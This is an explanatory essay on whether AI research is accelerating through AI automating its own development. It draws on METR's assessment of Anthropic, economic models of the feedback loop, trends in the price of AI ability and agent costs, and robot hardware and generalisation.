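This equation has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues use, with total research effort R in place of compute for experiments. The constant β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. In the long run, each doubling of effort produces r doublings of efficiency.

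As long as people do all the research, research effort grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. If a company triples its effort every year and r is one, its efficiency also triples every year. If it stops expanding, progress slows.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if r is above one and falls if r is below one. The table assumes that λ is one and the first doubling takes eight months.

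| Return to research, r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

With a return of two, infinitely many doublings would take only about 27 months, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the growth. With a return of one half, growth slows from exponential to linear. Efficiency then rises by the same amount every year, with no ceiling.

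Ideas get harder to find whenever β is positive, but the loop fades only if β is larger than λ.

### How strong the loop is now

AI does only part of the research today, so its effect on progress also depends on how much a better model helps with that research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in ability from more efficient software, and the gain in research effort from more able AI. If the product is above one, progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

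Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about one, meaning that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. Their figures imply that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

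At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.6. One doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.6 of a doubling, which leads to 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. A loop below the threshold can therefore make progress more than twice as fast as people and chips would alone. But the pace would settle at that higher level, and it would fall if staff and compute stopped growing.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is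 lower and the threshold is higher.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it falls short by a factor of less than two. Both say better data could change their answer.

Evidence from other industries is mostly discouraging, because research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more people to keep growth steady. Some of this decline in output per researcher may have had little to do with ideas becoming harder to find. Ekerdt, in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimates that the expansion of American research since 1960 drew in less able people and lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI model are equally able, so research done by AI would avoid this part of the problem.

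More copies of an AI researcher help little, however, if none of them can do a necessary part of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two effects of better technology, which lets a company run more AI researchers on each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because research needs all its tasks, extra copies bring diminishing returns unless that share keeps shrinking.

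### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other work, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The next table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

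| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below one, adding labour can speed up research only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of AI companies and gets opposite results from two versions of the analysis. Labour and compute replace each other easily in the first version, but σ is close to zero in the second, which allows for experiments that must grow along with frontier models. Cunningham and co-authors, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

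The disagreement is about whether results from small experiments hold for large models. If they do, more efficient software reduces the compute each test needs, and the same chips can run more tests. If ideas can be tested only on models near the frontier, each test needs more compute as models grow. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better algorithms cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier models. This suggests that some improvements help mainly at large scale and would not show up in small tests.

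A member of Google's Gemini team guessed that ten times as much compute would make the programme about five times faster, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. If ten times as much compute and labour together would make it ten times faster, and σ (the elasticity of substitution between the two) is one, ten times as much labour alone would only double its speed.

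Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds a second obstacle, the months it takes to train each new generation of models. It argues that AI could ease both obstacles by continuing to shorten experiments and training runs, since better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute they need. This would work only if developers used the savings to shorten runs, and they have often used them to train larger models instead.

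### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop in AI research comes from one company. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, compute, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

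METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the interval does not capture all the uncertainty.

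Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and the estimate rose when METR added unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

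METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute growth did not speed up enough to explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but believes that other causes contributed substantially when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff said that AI helps mostly as an assistant and that its fully independent contributions are still small.

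METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This is evidence against the strictest version of the compute objection, at least for that year. But METR changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it saw more detail, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

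Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

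According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the estimate could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if the index favours tasks that a computer can check, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again very recently, if further automation speeds up research more, or if the index understates the models' effect on real work.

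METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. It thought the public version understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

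### Why a doubling would be a large effect

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold acceleration is about what one should expect if AI makes programmers ten times as productive, though it may sound modest by comparison. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from software and training compute, whose growth rates add. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the effect and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

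Software progress depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one, then with compute fixed, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the company needs even more labour to hold its new pace. Cotra estimates that the required increase in labour is roughly tenfold, with a wide margin either way.

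The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. By the same steps, if AI really makes Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, software improves about 1.7 times as fast. If software and compute contribute equally, overall progress is then only about 1.4 times as fast.

Cotra writes that if the boost compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome requires a feedback loop with strength above the threshold. A single doubling of the pace does not show that the loop is that strong, since a loop of strength 0.6 could also produce one.

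### Spending, catching up and other explanations

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but emphasise that research spending has grown so fast that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

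Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, were sceptical of METR's assessment for similar reasons. The objections were that the public evidence lacks rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

These observations are compatible with METR's. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI agents that do research. AI contributes to the research through the agents the company pays to run, so it can be the main cause of the acceleration while each step still costs more. If Anthropic is buying its extra research effort with a fast-growing budget, though, progress will slow once the budget can't keep up.

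A rise in the research effort needed for each step also doesn't mean that AI research done by AI fails to offset diminishing returns, since steady progress has always required exponentially growing inputs. Anthropic has not published the more useful figure, which is how many doublings of total research effort it needed for each doubling of efficiency.

The other main explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In discussing the spring 2026 jump, Todd had noted that the company used to lag on the index. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

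Catching up is unlikely to explain all of the gain. If the field kept its old pace, a company would have to start about eleven months behind to make 1.9 years of progress in one year by closing the gap. But Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon of any model when it came out in November 2025. If the whole field sped up 1.4 times, a gap of about six months would be enough, which is more plausible but still large.

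Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other possible explanations for the acceleration, including a one-time jump, training aimed at the benchmarks, and a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning. Such a shift would leave total training compute unchanged, so METR's finding about compute does not rule it out. METR did see how Anthropic divided its compute and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but readers cannot check that judgement.

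### How far self-reports can mislead

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimate is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

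METR has good reason for caution. In a 2025 trial, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks in their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, so they had overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

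In METR's newer data, available by February 2026, developers who had returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the range ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR suspected that the true saving was larger, because many developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The experiment banned AI half the time, and it became harder to run as AI grew more useful and fewer developers wanted to work without it.

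An error like the one in 2025 would reduce the reported 12-fold gain to eightfold, but the error may be larger now because hardly anyone at Anthropic still works without AI, so staff have to estimate what their output would be without it. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.

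In a larger survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more *value* AI helped them produce in March 2026, to avoid counting work that is quick but not worth much. The answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times as much, far below the fourfold gain Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap is probably real, since Anthropic's staff had a stronger model.

Output is easier to count than productivity, but it can mislead. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI makes code easier to write, however, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. These measures are all rising, which is much stronger evidence for the direction of METR's finding than for any particular multiple.

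### Research judgement and full automation

By Amdahl's law, human judgement will set the pace of research if AI learns to do everything except choose which experiments are worth running. The evidence on whether AI has this judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI's research ideas higher than people's. In a follow-up, other researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the ideas, and the AI ideas lost most or all of their lead.

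Results also vary by type of technical work. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where a program can measure each improvement. The same models solve few complex debugging problems from AI research, according to their developers' documents. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

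Patel expects this to change suddenly. In his view, AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman in a few years by pursuing many promising ideas with enormous persistence. The comparison works best for ideas that are easy to test. A proof checker can judge a proof with little computation, but some training methods need a large experiment to show whether they help.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments, as separate abilities. Its Automated Coder milestone covers only coding, so a company could reach it and still depend on people to choose experiments. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was mid-2028.

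METR's assessment has led several forecasters to expect faster automation. Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the older AI 2027 scenario. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

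All these dates depend on extending short trends from one or two companies. They also rest on the assumption that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, although judgement may well be among the last. The dates are not firm, as the AI Futures Project's median moved by more than a year in a single update.

### What the loop can do to a ceiling

Faster research does not by itself move a ceiling on AI progress, so progress could accelerate rapidly and still level off early. On a logistic curve with a ceiling 1,000 times the present level and an initial doubling time of seven months, the inflection point is nearly six years away. If AI doubles the growth rate and the ceiling stays the same, the inflection point is less than three years away.

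AI research done by AI raises the ceiling if it finds methods that people would have missed. If it only finds the same methods sooner, Ge and colleagues' successive S-curves move closer together but the final level stays the same.

Automating AI research can also delay a slowdown caused by slower growth in inputs. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, for a combined twelvefold. If compute growth falls to twofold, efficiency has to grow sixfold to keep the same pace. On Cotra's assumptions, that takes about 2.7 times as much research labour at first, and more later as ideas get harder to find. It would also take more if experiments had to share the smaller supply of chips. A gain of that size is well within what Anthropic's staff report, though the trials show why their reports should be heavily discounted.

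Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which an acceleration could be short-lived. First, some components are close to a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Second, components that don't improve limit the overall gain from those that do, as in Amdahl's law. If AI makes one of two equally costly training processes ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same process adds only 9%, so progress stalls until someone improves the other process.

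The acceleration could also be limited to fields where a computer can check the result. An AI that gets better at optimising code can speed up the search for more efficient algorithms without improving much at medicine, management or law. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, but it measured this on well-specified tasks and is less sure that the trend extends to broader ones. If the acceleration is limited in this way, AI could keep speeding up research inside AI companies while its ability in other fields grew no faster than before, or levelled off for lack of suitable data.

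## Whether falling prices point away from a ceiling

Research done by AI needs large numbers of agents, and the price of running them has dropped very quickly. How strongly this drop counts as evidence against a ceiling depends on which price has fallen.

AI companies charge by the token, so the price per token is the easiest to look up, but it leaves out how many tokens a job takes. The price of a fixed level of ability is the least it costs to reach a given score on a given test with any model. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best model on the hardest task it can do. Both equal the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used.

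The price per token can rise while the cost of reaching a given score falls. On the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The total cost fell about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

In 2025 Epoch AI used six benchmarks to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. For each score that had once been a record, it found every model that matched the score at a lower price than any earlier model, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. On the science test GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored 53% at $0.12. The fitted line for GPT-4's level shows the price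 falling 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and levels, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write so many tokens that a price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. For April 2024 to November 2025, they found much slower declines, of 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition math problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the result is consistent with no decline.

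The newest estimate lies slightly above that range. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

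Some of this decline probably comes from developers training models to do well on particular benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell more slowly on benchmarks with randomised elements, which are harder to prepare for. In Roodman and Bye's figures, costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye put the initial decline at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and the decline two years later at 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. These rates compare new and old levels of ability, not earlier and later years, so a level first reached in 2026 could still become cheaper as quickly as one from 2024 did. The slower decline doesn't by itself show that AI progress is slowing, though Tom's Hardware suggests it could mean that.

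### Chips, algorithms, smaller models and margins

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into three causes. For chip costs, they used an earlier estimate of a 30% fall per year. To estimate the effect of competition, they compared the overall trend with the trend for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can't easily make a large profit on them. Gundlach and colleagues attributed the rest of the decline to algorithms. The table shows the split their results imply. The factors in each column multiply to give the total.

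| Cause | GPQA Diamond, per year | Competition mathematics, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The figures for algorithms agree closely, but they cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the algorithmic gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared. They suggest that developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed, which the test doesn't measure.

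Cheaper chips can keep lowering prices for years, but not steadily. The shortage of early 2026, for example, pushed rental prices up. Thinner margins can lower prices only so far, because a company can't sell below cost forever. A seller that keeps 70% of its revenue after paying for computing could cut its prices 3.3-fold before that margin was gone. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that cut would account for less than six months of the decline.

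OpenAI's margins have widened. *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025) relays a report by The Information that the share of revenue left after running models for paying users rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025, so the cost of serving those users fell from about 65% to 30% of what they paid. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspected that investors were subsidising the low prices. These figures count against that explanation for OpenAI's paid products, although they leave out free users and the cost of training.

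"Better algorithms" covers several kinds of improvement, some with more room left than others. One is quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model with fewer bits. The venture capital firm a16z listed it in 2024 among the causes of falling prices, but doubted that it would keep improving as fast. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 halves the storage twice, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit.

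Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can come close to its teacher but usually can't go far beyond it, so further gains depend on better teachers. Epoch AI also expects that below some minimum size, no training method can make a model a good general agent. It notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Distillation may therefore make the price of ability appear to have fallen further than it has.

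More efficient training and more concise reasoning have no obvious nearby limit. They are also the most relevant to whether AI progress will level off, because a developer can use the same improvements to build a stronger model instead of a cheaper one.

### The cost of the hardest tasks

The price of a given level of ability fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question. On the mathematics and software tests, spending made much less difference.

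Both trends can hold at once. For example, token prices could fall tenfold in a year while the hardest task that the best model can do comes to need ten times as many tokens.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens for this year's hardest task | 10 million | 10 million |
| Cost of this year's hardest task | $100 | $10 |
| Tokens for the hardest task of the day | 10 million | 100 million |
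| Cost of the hardest task of the day | $100 | $100 |

The frontier cost stays at $100, although every token is 90% cheaper. Whether the customer is better off depends on what the new task is worth. The $100 buys ten times as much work if the new task would take a person ten times as long as the old one, but only twice as much if it would take twice as long.

### Whether agents' costs rise faster than their time horizons

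*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, a December 2025 essay by Ord, is based on this comparison with human time. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a person. If hourly costs are rising, part of the growth in METR's graph comes from spending that customers may not be willing to match.

METR's total spending on each model overstates what the result required, because METR lets the model run until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how the length of task each model can do increases with the money spent on it. At first, task length grows at least in proportion to spending. Then the returns diminish, until extra spending adds almost nothing to task length.

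At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of the task lengths they can handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and it failed half of them.

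Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, and he concluded that real use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, he did not plot costs against release dates, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models may have been several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a rising bill is not a problem if the only cause is that the tasks are bigger. A person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. Progress would be unsustainable only if it came from spending a growing fraction of what a person would cost for the same work, since that fraction can grow only until AI costs as much as people do. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was sustainable, but it illustrates the argument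 with invented data.

Ord's figures partly support this reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 had the same lowest cost, 40 cents an hour, although Grok 4 was about a year newer and could do much longer tasks. Most of the high costs in his chart are for OpenAI's models, whose prices are in doubt.

Epoch AI objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. If a job costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, and prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 two years later. High costs at the frontier would then delay the use of a new ability without preventing it.

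Both arguments can be right, because the delay before a new ability becomes affordable might grow. Suppose each year's best model costs three times as much, relative to a person, as the previous year's, and the price of any given ability then falls tenfold a year. Each year's best model would take almost six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable ability would then improve at about two thirds of the speed of the frontier, so if the frontier doubled every 3.6 months, affordable ability would double every 5.3 months. On these assumptions, affordable ability falls further and further behind, as Ord predicts, but it still grows exponentially and has no ceiling.

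### What OpenAI's researchers spend

The clearest recent figures on spending at the frontier come from OpenAI. The table shows its researchers' daily use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI (2026) published the August figures in its first report on research acceleration and the October figures in its second. The September figures are from TechRadar.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
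|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, and $23,000 a day to almost $6 million. OpenAI pays less than this to run the agents, because its list prices include a margin. But when chips are scarce, the company can't sell the computing that its researchers use, so the list price is a reasonable measure of what it gives up.

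The increase does not mean that each task has become four times as expensive. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days. By mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the cost per task without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

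Researchers don't pay these bills themselves, so heavy use could partly be waste. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These sacrifices were hypothetical, but they suggest that users value the agents highly.

Spending cannot keep rising at this pace. Median daily spending per researcher grew 1.6-fold between September and October, and another year of such growth would take it to about $675,000. If the recent acceleration in AI research depends on spending that rises this fast, that acceleration will weaken unless agents also become cheaper or more productive.

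### What prices can show about a ceiling

The price of a fixed level of ability can keep falling long after the best models have stopped improving. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, according to figures in Tom's Hardware, while the energy they store per kilogram only roughly tripled. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Luna's low price on GPQA Diamond shows that an ability from early 2025 is now very cheap, but not how much more able the best models can become.

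If AI progress stopped, prices would be only a late and weak signal of it. No new levels of ability would appear, and the existing ones would age. By Roodman and Bye's figures, the price of a two-year-old level of ability still falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. Without better models to distill from, prices might fall somewhat more slowly than that, but the yearly reductions would still be large.

Rising costs at the frontier don't prove that a ceiling is near either. They would be a warning if each extra dollar bought less and less human work, but Ord's data are too limited to establish that. Current measurements of cost and time horizon for the same models, at the point where extra spending stops helping, would largely settle the question.

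Lower prices can also push the frontier of ability forward, because the same money buys more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries and a program can recognise a correct answer. If prices fall tenfold, the old price of one try now buys ten, and the chance of at least one success rises to 40%. A hundred tries raise it to over 99%. Cheaper attempts also make reinforcement learning cheaper.

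More attempts help only if they are independent and failures are partly due to luck. Ten times as many attempts would probably have helped little on the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

The gain is also small when people have to check the results. Suppose an attempt costs $10, checking it costs $40, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $100. If the price of AI falls tenfold, each success still costs $82. Better reliability would save much more than cheaper tokens in such work. The cost of human checking is one reason falling prices help most in fields where a computer can check the results.

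### Robot hardware

Robots have become cheaper too. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree priced its H1 humanoid at about $90,000 in 2023, its G1 at $16,000 in May 2024 and its R1 at $5,900 in July 2025. These are different machines, so the 15-fold drop from the H1 to the R1 doesn't show how much cheaper a comparable robot has become. The H1 is as tall as an adult, while the R1 is about 1.2 metres tall, weighs around 25 kilograms and has no working fingers in its basic version. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that the cost of manufacturing a humanoid had fallen by 40% in a year, from $50,000–$250,000 to $30,000–$150,000. This is probably a better guide to the trend, although it also covers a wide range of designs.

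These prices reflect cheaper motors, gears, sensors and batteries, and manufacturers' growing experience in assembling them. They don't measure ability. No robot price series is equivalent to the cost of a fixed benchmark score; an equivalent would track something like the cost of clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Hardware may not be the main expense. A $20,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $3.30 an hour, before repairs and electricity. If a person paid $30 an hour has to supervise two of these robots, that adds $15 an hour to the cost of each. Halving the price of the robot would reduce the total by only 9%, while halving the supervision it needs would reduce it by 41%.

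Cheap robots could still speed up progress, as cheap tokens do. Developers have far less data on physical movement than on text, and a laboratory that can buy fifteen robots for what one used to cost can collect more movement data. How much this helps depends on whether skills learned in one place, or on one robot body, transfer to others.

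## How general robots have become

Factory robots have reliably repeated programmed movements for decades, so success at one fixed job is weak evidence of progress in AI. A better sign is generality, meaning how well a system handles objects, rooms, tasks or robot bodies it wasn't trained on. Companies often test only one of these and describe the result as if it covered all four.

### From camera images to movements

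A robot foundation model is a large model trained on images, language and robot movements to control robots across many tasks. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA receives the robot's camera images, its joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and produces the next second or two of motor commands.

The best-known example is π0.5, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. Many other teams still build on it. A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text from the web, interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert turns that interpretation into movement.

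Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe how the action expert learns. The training program takes a recorded movement a and mixes it with random noise ε:

x = t · ε + (1 − t) · a

Here t is the share of noise, between 0 and 1. The action expert receives x and the interpreted scene, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise and goes the opposite way in a few steps, until it reaches a movement that suits the scene. The robot carries out part of that movement, takes new images and repeats the process.

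Most of the recorded movements come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a wider mix of training data for the successor model, including videos of people and recordings of robots working by themselves, sometimes badly. The company labels each recording with its speed and quality, so the model can learn from clumsy attempts without treating them as good examples.

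Two other approaches spread in 2026. One is the world action model, which predicts the next camera images along with the robot's movements, so it must learn how those movements will change the scene. The other uses a general language model, such as GPT-6 Astra, to control the robot. The language model writes short programs that request an image, measure where an object is and send the gripper there, while ordinary control software works out how each joint should move.

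### New rooms, new tasks and new bodies

*π0.5* (2025) tested its model only in homes absent from the training data. The researchers measured performance in mock homes and finally checked the model in three real ones. Performance rose with the number of training homes, and at about 100 homes it nearly matched that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. Unfamiliar rooms therefore explained only a small part of the remaining failures on the few chores tested, and even thousands more training homes might have helped little.

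In September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results from a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, with no credit for partly finished tasks. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure measured these results itself. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, so the result is good evidence about new homes but not about other chores.

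*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models usually perform better when the lighting or background changes than when the camera angle or starting positions change. A company could therefore get a good score in "new" rooms by keeping the camera and the objects where they were in training.

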